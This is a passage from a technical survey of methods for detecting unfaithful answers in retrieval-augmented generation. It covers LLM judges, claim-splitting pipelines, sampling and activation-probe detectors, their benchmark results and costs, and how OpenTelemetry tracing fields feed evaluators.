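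Es and colleagues tested Ragas on 50 questions about events from 2022 onwards. ChatGPT answered each question twice, once with a Wikipedia passage and once without, and annotators chose the more faithful answer. Ragas, with GPT-3.5 as its judge, gave the chosen answer the higher score 95% of the time. ChatGPT did so 72% of the time when asked to rate each answer from 0 to 10. But the events were too recent for the model's training data, so many answers written without the passage must have been badly wrong. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well either method detects a single false claim among several true ones.

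*ragR* (2026) reimplements the Ragas metrics in the programming language R and compares a language-model judge with two human annotators on three document collections. The judge generally agreed with the annotators, but less so when the task was to identify unsupported statements.

### Checking passages, then the whole source

A judge that reads a long source in one pass can miss a contradiction, while one that reads it in short passages can miss support spread across several of them. Yu and colleagues' detector, RT4CHART, combines both kinds of reading.

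1. A language model splits each sentence of the answer into claims. It doesn't see the source, which therefore can't influence the wording of the claims.
2. A program cuts the source into chunks of 25 sentences, each overlapping the next by ten. A judge labels every claim against every chunk as entailed, contradicted or not in the context.
3. A fixed rule merges the labels for each claim. One contradiction outweighs any amount of support. If there is none, one supporting chunk is enough.
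4. The judge checks each claim again, this time against the whole source. If a chunk supported or contradicted the claim, the prompt points to that chunk as a hint, but the judge has to find the evidence afresh.
5. If any claim is still contradicted or missing from the source, the answer is unfaithful.

In the free-trial example, Yu and colleagues use chunks of two sentences. No single chunk supports the claim that verified new users can get a one-time extension, so the first check labels the claim "not in the context". The second check, which covers all the rules together, changes the label to "entailed". The claim about priority email support fails both checks.

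Yu and colleagues measured what the layers contribute, using GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. On 408 relabelled RAGTruth answers, checking against the whole source raised recall from 0.655 to 0.718 and left precision almost unchanged. On a larger set of 2,675 answers, this check made no difference to F1. They also replaced all the steps with one prompt that asks directly for the unsupported text spans. On the smaller set, this prompt scored an F1 of 0.727 for whole answers, not far below the full method's 0.776. The full method's main advantage was in locating the errors, where it scored an F1 of 0.404 for marked text, compared with 0.081 for the single prompt.

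### Claims that go missing or change

Splitting can introduce errors before any checking starts. If the model shortens "about 250 people" to "250 people", a reasonable approximation becomes a claim that contradicts the source. For this reason, Yu and colleagues instruct their model to keep negations, quantities, times and expressions of possibility.

A judge can also miss a claim by leaving it out when it splits the answer into claims. DeepEval's sample prompt for users who want to write their own splitting prompt includes the sentence "CNN claims that the sun is 3 times smaller than earth" and gives an empty list as the correct output. A judge that follows this example will never check whether the source says that CNN claimed this. FACTS has a label for sentences that need no support, so a factual statement also goes unchecked if a judge mistakes it for an opinion and gives it that label.

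Yu and colleagues compared splitting an answer into claims one sentence at a time with splitting the whole answer at once. On question answering, splitting by sentence had a recall of 0.892 and a precision of 0.735, compared with 0.830 and 0.755 for splitting the whole answer. Recall may be lower for the whole answer because the model skips some claims, though the experiment did not count skipped claims directly. Overall F1 was nearly the same, at 0.844 and 0.839.

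*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on splitting. It compares the same trained classifiers on whole summaries and on claims that Llama 3.3 70B extracted from those summaries, so only the splitting differed. The table averages balanced accuracy over three of the paper's four datasets. It omits FaithBench because that dataset's articles were selected partly using disagreements involving two of these classifiers, HHEM-2.1-Open and TrueTeacher.

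| Classifier | Whole summary | Claim by claim |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-large | 61.0% | 66.0% |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa-large | 65.0% | 71.3% |
| TrueTeacher | 65.5% | 62.3% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 70.1% | 67.3% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 79.4% | 74.8% |

Splitting summaries into claims helped the two classifiers that were weakest on whole summaries and hurt the other three. The best classifier lost almost five points. Splitting may hurt because each additional claim is another chance for a false alarm, as each additional sentence is when a tool takes the minimum score over sentences.

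Pronouns can also cause errors. If the Vantaa answer had also mentioned a plant in Turku, the model might assign the headcount to the wrong plant by misreading "It" in the sentence about staff. The judge would then check a claim that the answer never made. Yu and colleagues require claims without unresolved pronouns but do not report how often their model breaks this rule. Rewriting sentences to stand alone brought no gain in the earlier MiniCheck experiment, but that result is weak evidence about sources that cover several subjects.

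A judge can misread a claim even when the claim reaches it unchanged. Luo and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 tended to pass a summary if its wording resembled the article's, even when the meaning differed. RT4CHART can similarly miss a change in certainty, such as from "the plant may close" in the source to "the plant will close" in the answer. It can also flag faithful answers when the source repeats or contradicts itself.

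### What the judge already knows

A language model that has learned that Vantaa is in Finland may accept the claim even when the source doesn't contain it. An example in *Faithfulness*, part of the documentation for the Ragas toolkit, illustrates the problem. The answer gives January 15, 1967 as the date of the first Super Bowl. The source gives that date for the "First AFL–NFL World Championship Game" and never uses the words "Super Bowl". GPT-4o mini, the judge in the example, gives the answer a score of 1.0. Most people would accept this score because the two names refer to the same game, but that link comes from outside the source.

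In a test by Tamber and colleagues, a judge passed as consistent 50 of the 84 summaries that FaithBench's annotators had marked "benign", meaning that they contained information that was absent from the article but supported by world knowledge. The judge was o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, which was also given human-labelled summaries of the same article (a method called FaithJudge). When the researchers added "benign" as a possible label, the judge used it for only 10 of the 84 and labelled 51 consistent. The annotators often disagreed about such cases, so some of these verdicts are arguable. Still, a company that wants every statement to come from its own documents can't assume that a judge will enforce this.

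Judge prompts differ in how firmly they restrict the use of outside knowledge. Under the original Ragas prompt, the judge checks whether "the information present in the context" supports a statement, but the prompt doesn't mention outside knowledge. The FACTS prompt prohibits outside knowledge except for trivial facts, and the judge has to decide which facts are trivial.

### Judges and their own model families

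Google DeepMind (2024) chose judges from three companies for the FACTS benchmark in case a judge gave higher scores to models from its own family. Jacovi and colleagues found that judges rated their own responses 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. However, GPT-4o scored its own responses lower than those of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the benchmark's public prompts, and higher than both on the private prompts. These gaps are about as large as the statistical uncertainty in the scores.

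Tamber and colleagues looked for the same bias in 2025 and found no clear sign of it. Three models each judged the answers of all three, with these counts of hallucinated responses:

| Model that wrote the responses | Judged by o3-mini | Judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judged by Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
| o3-mini | 64 | 29 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

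No judge ranked its own model first. The judges differed far more in strictness. Llama 4 Maverick flagged more than three times as many hallucinations in o3-mini's responses as Gemini did. These judges had human-labelled examples, which may have reduced any favouritism, so a judge that works from instructions alone may still favour its own model.

The evidence that judges strongly favour models from their own family when scoring faithfulness is therefore weak, but using a judge from another family is an easy precaution. DeepEval uses GPT-5.4 by default, so a company whose own system runs on a GPT model has to change a setting to do this. The second version of FACTS Grounding uses judges only from Google and OpenAI, so if judges do favour models from their own family, Claude models are now at a disadvantage there.

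### Verdicts without a threshold

A judge writes its verdict in words instead of computing a score. If the prompt asks for "yes" or "no", the software receives only that word, with no sign of whether the decision was close. A company that gets too many false alarms has no threshold to adjust, so it has to reword the prompt, switch models or combine several verdicts. Each of these can change verdicts less predictably than adjusting a threshold would.

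Unlike a classifier's score, the Ragas score is the share of an answer's claims that the judge accepts. With four claims, it can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and a claim that the judge barely accepted counts as much as an obvious one. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 lets through answers with a larger share of rejected claims, but it doesn't make the judge more lenient about any claim. DeepEval's default threshold is 0.5, so an answer can pass with half of its claims rejected. Its strict mode requires a perfect score.

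Some toolkits ask the judge for a rating instead. Luo and colleagues tried a scale from 1 to 10, and Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, uses five levels from "Not At All" to "Completely Yes". Such scales are coarse, so a judge can give two answers the same score. When Es and colleagues had ChatGPT rate pairs of answers from 0 to 10, they had to break ties at random.

DeepEval has an option in which a language model extracts the claims and a separate model, Jev, gives the probability that each one passes. DeepEval labels a claim truthful if its probability is above 0.65, contradictory if it is below 0.35, and borderline if it is in between. If "The plant is in Finland" scored 0.55, a user could see that the decision was close.

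### What a judge costs

The price of running a judge depends mainly on how often it has to read the source. Documents in FACTS Grounding average 2,500 tokens. With the structured FACTS prompt, the judge reads the document once to score a ten-sentence response. With another of the seven prompts, the judge checks one piece of the response at a time. If each piece is a sentence, it reads the document ten times, or about 25,000 tokens. Ragas reads the source once but needs an additional call to split the answer.

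RT4CHART does much more work. It divides a source of 100 sentences into six overlapping chunks, so an answer with ten claims needs 60 checks against chunks and ten against the whole source, besides the work of splitting the answer into claims. Yu and colleagues paid $27.93 to check 2,675 answers with GPT-4o mini, or about one cent each, which comes to about $10,400 for a million answers. MiniCheck-FT5, the small classifier that checked 13,000 claims for 24 cents in 2024, would cost about $185 for a million answers of ten sentences. The first figure is more than 50 times the second, though the comparison is rough because the sources differ in length and prices have changed since.

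Using several judges multiplies computing costs. Jacovi and colleagues consider several judges necessary when the judges are also ranked on the leaderboard. Tamber and colleagues use one judge to reduce these costs.

A cheaper method uses the language model only to split the answer into claims. For the second step, Ragas lets users replace the judge with HHEM-2.1-Open, a classifier that decides whether each claim has support. This change may give the same answer a different score, even though the metric and its formula stay the same.

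## What can a detector learn without comparing the answer with the source?

Classifiers and judges both check an answer against its source. Other detectors look for signs that the model was uncertain when it wrote the answer. They rely on the idea that a model answers consistently when it has learned something well but gives varying answers when it has to guess. These detectors also work without a source, such as when a chatbot answers a trivia question from memory, and researchers have mostly tested them on such questions. The results therefore usually measure how well a detector finds factual errors, which may differ from how well it finds answers that are unfaithful to a source.

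*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, June 2026) groups these detectors by the access they need. Some need only the model's text. Others need the probability the model gave each token, or the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A company that uses a closed model through its maker's interface can't read the activations.

### Asking the same question several times

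SelfCheckGPT has a model answer the same prompt several times and measures whether the answers agree, so it needs only text. Manakul, Liusie and Gales presented it in *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) as a method that works with any model and requires no outside information. *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) lists five ways to measure agreement: similarity of meaning (BERTScore), question answering, short word sequences, natural language inference (NLI), and a prompt to a language model. Li and colleagues implement the NLI version.

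1. The model writes an answer, then five more from the same prompt, with some randomness in the choice of words.
2. A program splits the first answer into sentences.
3. An NLI model takes each extra answer as the premise and each sentence as the hypothesis, and gives the probability that the extra answer contradicts the sentence.
4. For each sentence, the program averages these probabilities over the extra answers.
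5. The highest average becomes the score for the whole answer. A high score indicates a likely hallucination.

As a formula:

> score = maxⱼ (1/K) × Σₖ C(k, j)

K is the number of extra answers, and C(k, j) is the probability that extra answer k contradicts sentence j.

Suppose the model that wrote the Vantaa answer writes five more. All five place the plant in Finland. Four give the headcount as 240, as the source does, and the third says "about 250". These probabilities of contradiction are illustrative:

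| Sentence in the first answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The plant, in Finland, opened in 2011." | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| "It employs about 250 people and makes vehicle batteries." | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

The score is 0.54, so a threshold of 0.5 flags the answer. But if all five extra answers had contained "about 250", every probability in the second row would be around 0.03 and the answer would pass, although the figure in the source is 240. A serious error, such as misreading the opening year as 2001, would also pass if the model made it in all six answers, because no answer would contradict another. "Finland" also gets a low score because the model adds it every time.

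The NLI version can also miss an error that appears only once. If the first answer mentions a staff canteen and the others don't, they neither support nor contradict that detail, and the score counts only contradiction. The BERTScore version compares each sentence with the most similar sentence in each extra answer, so it would give the canteen a worse score, as it would a correct detail that the other answers left out. Two versions of SelfCheckGPT can therefore disagree about an answer even when they use identical samples.

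Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 passages that GPT-3 had written, mostly about individual people. It outperformed the methods they compared it with. The version that prompts a language model did best, but it required a lot of computation. They labelled the sentences for factual accuracy, so the test provides little evidence about how well the method detects answers that are unfaithful to a supplied source.

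### Errors that repeat

Darshan and colleagues (September 2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, measured how much repeated errors matter. They took questions from three collections and asked four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each question three times, without any source text. They counted a question as hallucinated if none of the three answers contained the correct one. They separated cases in which at least two of the wrong answers agreed from those in which all three differed. For example, one model answered baseball all three times when asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, but the correct answer is football. The same model answered "various", James Horner and The Doors when asked who composed "The Mission", but the correct answer is Ennio Morricone.

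Disagreement between answers distinguished the varying errors from correct answers with an AUC (another name for AUROC) of 0.80 to 0.96, depending on the model and collection. For repeated errors, the AUC was 0.34 to 0.55, which is about the same as guessing or worse. Values below 0.5 mean that repeated errors tended to show less disagreement than correct answers, probably because a question counted as correct even if the model got it right only once in three attempts.

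Darshan and colleagues warn that this comparison is partly circular. They used agreement between answers both to sort the errors and to score them, and the two measures are almost perfectly correlated (0.94 to 1.00 in absolute value). Errors selected for low disagreement will therefore get low disagreement scores. To address this, the team kept the same groups but scored the errors in other ways. When they compared the wording of the full answers, varying errors were still easier to detect for every model and collection, by 0.13 to 0.29. When they compared meaning, the gap was 0.08 to 0.26.

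Those scores still came from the same answers used to form the groups. For one model, LLaDA, Darshan and colleagues collected 18 answers to each of 150 questions, then used nine to form the groups and the other nine to compute the scores. The gap remained on two collections but nearly disappeared on the third, PopQA, where it was 0.07 for wording and 0.02 for meaning.

Their strictest test scored each answer without comparing it with others. LLaDA and Dream are diffusion models, which refine a passage over many steps, so a detector can follow how their confidence changes during a single run. For LLaDA, varying errors were again easier to detect than repeated ones on all three collections, by 0.09 to 0.12. For Dream, the difference was in the same direction on all three but statistically significant on only one. Detection of repeated errors now had an AUC of 0.60 to 0.79, which is better than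 chance. The experiment did not cover models that write one token after another, as most language models do.

Repeated errors made up 59% to 77% of the hallucinations of three models, but only 16% to 30% of Dream's. When asked for Dickens's unfinished novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* every time, while Dream gave three different wrong answers. A sampling detector would therefore probably catch Dream's error and miss LLaDA's. The percentages depend on what counts as the same answer. When Darshan and colleagues counted answers as the same only if they entailed each other, LLaDA's share on PopQA fell from 65% to 20%.

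### Token probabilities and activations

Perplexity measures how unlikely the model found its own answer:

> perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σₜ log pₜ)

T is the number of tokens, and pₜ is the probability the model gave to token t. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, and the model gave "250" a probability of 0.2 and every other token 0.9. The perplexity is 1.20, compared with 1.11 if "250" had also received 0.9. One doubtful number hardly changes the average, just as one unsupported sentence hardly changes the SummaC-ZS score. A low probability may reflect an unusual choice of words rather than a doubtful fact.

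Semantic entropy reduces the effect of wording by grouping sampled answers that entail each other. The entropy is −Σ pᶜ log pᶜ, where pᶜ is the share of the probability in group c. If four of five equally weighted answers give 240 and the other gives 250, the entropy is 0.50. If all five agree, the entropy is 0, whether they are right or wrong.

SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023, is a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. Researchers run the model on many prompts and answers, record the activations at one layer (8,192 numbers per token in Llama 3.3 70B), and train the probe to separate answers labelled correct from answers labelled wrong. The probe then estimates the probability that a new answer is wrong. It needs no extra samples, and it could catch an error the model repeats if the activations differ from those for a correct answer.

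A detector may need labelled errors to learn to recognise hallucinations without comparing the answer with the source. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that detecting hallucinations from correct examples alone is equivalent to language identification, a problem theorists have long known is hard. Reliable detection is possible in theory if the detector also has labelled errors.

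### Test questions that contained the answers

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, May 2026) tested 22 detectors and found that four of its six datasets made many probes look better than they were. These datasets come with prewritten answers, and the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated one. Because the model is given these answers instead of writing its own, a setup called teacher forcing, its activations reflect the answers' wording. If correct and hallucinated answers are worded differently, a probe can learn that difference without detecting any uncertainty.

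To measure the effect, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a control that compares only the words of the hallucinated answer with those of the correct one. The control needs the correct answer, so it isn't a usable detector. On HaluEval, one of the four datasets, it reached an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for DRIFT, their own probe, which tracks how activations change between layers. When the model wrote its own answers, DRIFT dropped to 0.62. Across the datasets, they estimate that teacher forcing inflated AUROC by up to 0.43.

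They describe the other two datasets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, as free of supplied answers. These are the results with Llama 3.3 70B:

| Detector | What it uses | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | activations and labelled examples | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| DRIFT | changes in activations between layers, and labelled examples | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI version | ten extra answers | 0.54 | 0.54 |
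| Log-Prob | average token log-probability | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| P(True) | the model's assessment of its own answer | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, and that none was significantly better than guessing. But their full results contain two scores outside that range, 0.39 for a probe called PRISM and 0.78 for a probe that measures how activations vary across ten samples. If the 0.78 is correct, at least one method works on RAGTruth.

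Wording may explain part of the 0.91 on HaluBench, since the control that compares only words scored 0.77 there. In a separate test of transfer between datasets, a DRIFT probe trained on HaluBench scored 0.80 on that dataset but 0.52 on RAGTruth. A company would therefore probably have to train a probe on labelled answers from its own system. The number needed may be manageable, since SAPLMA and DRIFT came close to their best results on one dataset with 250 labelled examples.

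The probe that measures variation in activations scored 0.82 on HaluBench but 0.27 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. High variation indicated an error on HaluBench but a correct answer on TruthfulQA, where reversing the probe's predictions would raise its score to 0.73. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute the low score to myths that models produce with little variation.

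### Answer length as a detector

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) found a problem with the labels used to test uncertainty methods. Many researchers label an answer as a hallucination if it shares too few words with a reference answer, as measured by ROUGE, but a correct answer can fail this test because it is long. When the paper used GPT-4o mini as the judge instead, the AUROC of perplexity for Mistral 7B on one set of questions fell from 0.852 to 0.584. This is a drop of 31% from the original score, though the paper reports it as 45.9% because it divides by the lower score.

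Even with the judge's labels, wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones. Janiak and colleagues therefore tried answer length as a detector and averaged its AUROC over three sets of questions that models answered from memory.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
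| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Length of a single answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |

For Mistral, the average length of ten answers detected hallucinations better than either EigenScore or perplexity. EigenScore measures how much activations vary across samples, but its correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so it may largely be measuring length. These were short answers to factual questions. In a RAG system, an answer may be long because the user asked for detail, so length could be a much worse indicator of hallucination there.

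### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

Li and colleagues ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using the same answers and labels for each. More access to the model did not ensure better detection. With Llama 3.2 3B, the groups of detectors that use text, probabilities and activations each had an average AUROC of 0.66. Individual detectors differed much more. MIND, a probe trained on labelled answers, averaged 0.75, while CCS, which also uses activations but learns without labels, averaged 0.57. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number gave 0.58.

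On RAGTruth, Li and colleagues obtained much higher scores than Hussain and Kantarcioglu did. The ranges below cover four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

| Detector | Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI version | 0.54 | 0.61–0.71 |
| Token probabilities | 0.52 | 0.62–0.74 |
| SAPLMA | 0.46 | 0.70–0.78 |
| PRISM | 0.39 | 0.60–0.80 |

The most important difference may be which models wrote the answers. RAGTruth's human labels are for answers written by 2023 models, so Hussain and Kantarcioglu were presumably measuring Llama 3.3 70B's activations as it processed other models' text. Those activations might not reflect the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text. Li and colleagues had each model write new answers and measured that model's signals. However, GPT-4o mini labelled the new answers, and its labels may be less reliable than human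 labels.

Li and colleagues also used the test answers to decide whether a high score should mean more or less risk. Choosing the direction this way turns an AUROC of 0.46 into 0.54, and none of their reported AUROCs is below 0.5. The two papers used different versions of SAPLMA, with Hussain and Kantarcioglu using logistic regression on the last token's activations and Li and colleagues training a small neural network on activations averaged over the answer. These results therefore don't establish how well SAPLMA works for RAG.

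Every type of detector had difficulty with summaries. On XSum, a collection of one-sentence news summaries, the best result for any detector with any of the four models was 0.70.

Sampling was also slow. In a test with Llama 3.2 3B, the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT took 441 seconds for 100 examples, nearly all of it spent generating five extra answers for each example. Perplexity took 4.5 seconds and SAPLMA took 4.6.

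### Uncertainty and faithfulness

If two answers to the same prompt contradict each other, a consistent source can't support both, so disagreement is a good reason to check an answer, though it doesn't show which one is unfaithful. Agreement is much weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a model may add the same background knowledge or misread the same sentence every time.

Suppose someone changes the headcount in the Vantaa source from 240 to 500 after the model has written its six answers. A classifier or judge that compares the answer with the new source should reject "about 250". The SelfCheckGPT score would stay the same because it depends only on the six answers. The original source influenced those answers through the prompt, but SelfCheckGPT never checks whether they match it.

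If the prompt includes the source, the model's activations depend on both the source and the answer, so a probe trained on faithfulness labels could in principle learn to recognise a mismatch between them. The RAGTruth scores from Li and colleagues are compatible with this, but those from Hussain and Kantarcioglu are not.

A company that has the source can use perplexity, which takes little compute, to help decide which answers to send first to a judge that takes much more. But if the judge never checks the remaining answers, errors to which the model assigned high probability will go undetected.

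## How do tracing tools record and score answers in live use?

In live use, a detector usually reads its inputs from a log. Tracing software records each request to a RAG system as a trace, with one step for each operation, such as searching for passages or calling the model. The tools call each step a "span", but these are different from the spans of text that some detectors mark. A detector that runs on traces, which the tools call an "evaluator", then reads the question, the source and the answer, and adds a score. If the source text in the trace differs from what the model saw, even a good detector can return the wrong verdict.

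### One request, from question to score

Several tracing tools follow OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common names and formats for monitoring data. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines steps for retrieval, model calls and tool use. If an employee asks an internal assistant "What is the Vantaa plant?" and the search finds the two-sentence source about it, stored as document plants-07, the trace could contain the fields below. The values are invented, and the full field names all begin with "gen_ai".

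| Part of the trace | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval step | retrieval.query.text | What is the Vantaa plant? |
| | retrieval.documents | id: plants-07, score: 0.91 |
| Model step | input.messages | instructions, the text of plants-07 and the question |
| | output.messages | The plant, in Finland, opened in 2011. It employs about 250 people and makes vehicle batteries. |
| | usage.input_tokens | 212 |
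| | response.id | resp-583 |
| Evaluation result | evaluation.name | Faithfulness |
| | evaluation.score.value | 0.0 |
| | evaluation.score.label | unfaithful |
| | evaluation.explanation | The source does not mention Finland. |
| | response.id | resp-583 |

The 0.91 in the retrieval step is the search engine's estimate of how relevant the document is to the question. It does not measure whether the answer is faithful.

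The evaluator can run seconds or days after the model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* calls for the evaluator to attach its result to the step it judged, or to include the response's ID if the step is unknown. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) explains that OpenTelemetry only provides a standard place to record a score that another program has produced.

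The label matters because the number alone is ambiguous. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* warns that a score of 1 can mean "relevant" in one evaluation system and "not relevant" in another. Faithfulness scores have the same problem. HHEM and LettuceDetect score in opposite directions, so a chart that averaged the two would be meaningless. The evaluation result also has a field for errors, such as a judge that timed out. Software that treats a missing score as zero would count each of these failures as an unfaithful answer.

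### When the evaluator sees a different text

By default, OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out the prompt and the answer, because both can be long and contain personal data, so a company has to switch the recording on. OpenTelemetry considers it suitable to put the full text in the trace during testing, for example. For live systems with heavy traffic or sensitive data, it recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting a reference in the trace. An evaluator then needs permission to read the second store and a way to follow the reference. When the project moved the conventions to a new location in June 2026, they had no common format for these references, so each company had to devise its own.

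An evaluator that takes its source text from the retrieval step may receive no passages. The step's list of documents is also not recorded by default, and each entry needs only an ID and a relevance score. The evaluator can use the ID to look up the text, but this works only if nobody has edited the document since the model answered.

The Vantaa answer shows how each kind of mismatch could affect a verdict.

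| What happened to the record | Likely effect on the verdict |
|---|---|
| The trace has the document's ID but not its text. | The evaluator has no source and may reject every claim. |
| Software cut the source after its first sentence. | "Vehicle batteries" loses its support, which causes a false alarm. |
| Software cut the answer after its first sentence. | The headcount and the batteries go unchecked. |
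| A privacy filter replaced "240" with "[number]". | The evaluator can't tell whether "about 250" is close enough. |
| An editor changed the headcount to 310 before the evaluator fetched the document. | "About 250" now contradicts the source. |
| The search also found a page that places the plant in Finland, but the application left it out of the prompt. | "Finland" passes, although the model never saw the page. |

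Shortening the source mostly causes false alarms, and shortening the answer hides errors. Both can happen without a software fault, because the conventions let tracing tools truncate messages and many monitoring systems limit field length. The conventions also let a company run its own code on messages before the tool records them. If that code removes names or numbers, the trace contains the edited version rather than the original that the model saw.

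The best record of what the model saw is the input of the model step, which must list the messages in the order the application sent them. This record is also available to companies that trace requests at a gateway, a server through which applications send their model calls. Wang, whose employer TrueFoundry sells a gateway, notes that a gateway cannot observe retrieval inside the application. The gateway still receives the prompt, which includes the retrieved passages. However, a TrueFoundry setting removes the company's own input and output fields from exported traces and keeps details such as token counts and timing. With that setting on, an evaluator that depends on those fields has nothing to check.

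Using the whole prompt as the source also has a drawback, because the prompt may include instructions, examples and earlier messages as well as passages. If the instructions describe the company as a Finnish manufacturer, a judge could accept "Finland" on that basis. The company has to decide whether that counts as support before it reads the scores.

Comparing token counts is an easy way to check for missing text. The model step records how many tokens the model received. If that number is 3,200 and the recorded prompt contains about 900, the evaluator is working from an incomplete source.

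Joining passages into one text for the evaluator can change their meaning, even when none are missing. Arize Phoenix, an open-source tracing tool, takes the source as a single string of text. Arize's *Faithfulness* recommends joining several documents with clear separators, and its sample code puts a blank line between them. Suppose the search returned the two Vantaa sentences as separate passages, with a passage about a plant in Turku ranked between them. In the joined text, "It makes batteries for buses" would follow the description of Turku. If the prompt had given each passage a heading with the plant's name but the joined text left the headings out, the evaluator would lack the information that showed the model which plant "It" meant.

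### Wrong passage or wrong answer

An answer can be wrong because the search found the wrong text or because the model departed from the right text. A trace helps to tell these causes apart. Suppose a user asks for today's headcount at the Vantaa plant. The current page lists 240 employees, and an old page from 2019 lists 180. The search can return either page, and the model can follow or depart from the page it receives, so there are four possible combinations.

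| Page in the prompt | Answer | Faithful? | Correct? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| current | 240 | yes | yes | nothing |
| 2019 | 180 | yes | no | retrieval |
| current | 180 | no | no | generation |
| 2019 | 240 | no | yes | retrieval and generation |

The two answers of 180 look identical to the user but need different repairs. The company should remove the old page or improve the search after a retrieval failure, and change the prompt or the model after a generation failure. A faithfulness evaluator flags only the generation failure. The last combination is the easiest to overlook because the user got the right number, but the old page is still in the index and could be retrieved for the next question.

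Arize has one evaluator that checks whether the retrieved text is relevant to the request and another that checks whether the answer is factually accurate. The 2019 page would probably pass a relevance check because it is about the right plant and contains a headcount. Detecting that the page is out of date requires either a date in the record or a reference answer.

Sometimes the fault lies between retrieval and the model call. For example, the search finds the current page, but the application drops it because the prompt is too long. The trace then lists the right document in the retrieval step but not in the model's input, so someone who looked only at the retrieval step would blame the model.

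### Conventions that are still changing

Not every application writes the fields shown in the Vantaa trace. The database company Greptime (2026) lists the main changes to the conventions. Version 1.37 replaced the separate record for every chat message with one field each for the instructions, input and output. Version 1.38 added the evaluation result, and version 1.40 added the retrieval step. In June 2026 the project moved the generative AI conventions to their own repository. Wang found that on August 21, 2026, the conventions still had "Development" status and the new repository had no official release.

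OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lets tracing software that used version 1.36 or earlier keep its old format until a user opts in to the new one. Two applications in the same company can therefore record the same kind of request differently, and an evaluator set up for one may get empty fields from the other.

Some tools also add their own fields. TruLens' *Semantic Conventions* uses OpenTelemetry's names for model calls and tool use, but its own names for an evaluation's identity, its cost and anything else without an OpenTelemetry equivalent. A company that switches tracing tools may have to reconfigure where its evaluators look for the source.

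### What the built-in evaluators ask for

Phoenix's faithfulness evaluator needs the user's question, the answer and the source. It needs the question because an answer's meaning often depends on it. Suppose a user asks how many people work in Vantaa, the search returns only a passage saying that the Turku plant employs 90 people, and the model answers "It employs 90 people." The answer appears to match the passage until a careful judge reads the question and sees that "It" means Vantaa, so the passage doesn't support the claim.

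Arize's Phoenix faithfulness evaluator returns a label, an explanation and a score of 1 for faithful or 0 for unfaithful, so users don't set a threshold. Its documentation defines an unfaithful answer as one that contradicts the source or contains information missing from it. The user chooses the model that judges the answer. Arize's sample code uses GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so anyone who copies the code without changing the model gets a judge several generations old. Arize also recommends adapting the prompt to each application. Two companies that both report "Phoenix faithfulness" may therefore use different judges with different instructions.

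Field names vary even within one package. A second Phoenix evaluator, which detects hallucinations, calls the source "reference" instead of "context". Arize provides a function that maps a company's own field names to the expected ones. If someone maps the wrong field, such as a document's title instead of its text, the evaluator will still return a label.

Maxim's *Faithfulness*, the documentation of another testing platform, describes an evaluator that looks for contradictions and returns a number from 0 to 1. It compares the answer with both the source and the user's question, so a question about "your Finnish plant in Vantaa" would itself support "Finland" in the answer. Earlier messages are an optional input, but a company should include them if its users ask follow-up questions such as "And how many people work there?"

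The table compares these evaluators with others already described. Its last column applies each definition to the Vantaa answer, assuming a judge that accepts "about 250" for 240 but doesn't infer the country.

| Evaluator | What counts as the source | What lowers the score | Output | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arize Phoenix | the text passed in as context | unsupported or contradictory information | 1 or 0 | 0 |
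| Langfuse | retrieved documents | claims the documents neither state nor directly imply | share of claims, 0 to 1 | 0.75 |
| DeepEval | retrieved text | contradictions | share of claims, with a default threshold of 0.5 | 1, a pass |
| Maxim | context and the user's question | contradictions | 0 to 1 | close to 1 |
| Strands Agents | the conversation so far | statements without a basis in the conversation | five levels | probably a middle level |

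These differences would exist even if no judge made a mistake, because the tools define the measure differently. Most of these tools call it "faithfulness", so the names don't reveal the differences.

Microsoft Azure, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud sell similar checks, usually with a name based on "grounding". Customers also need to find out what each of these checks counts as the source, whether it fails an answer for adding something true but unsupported, whether a high score is good or bad, and what the default threshold is. The provider can change the model behind a check, so a company that compares scores over time should record the version with each score.

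### Blocking answers or scoring a sample

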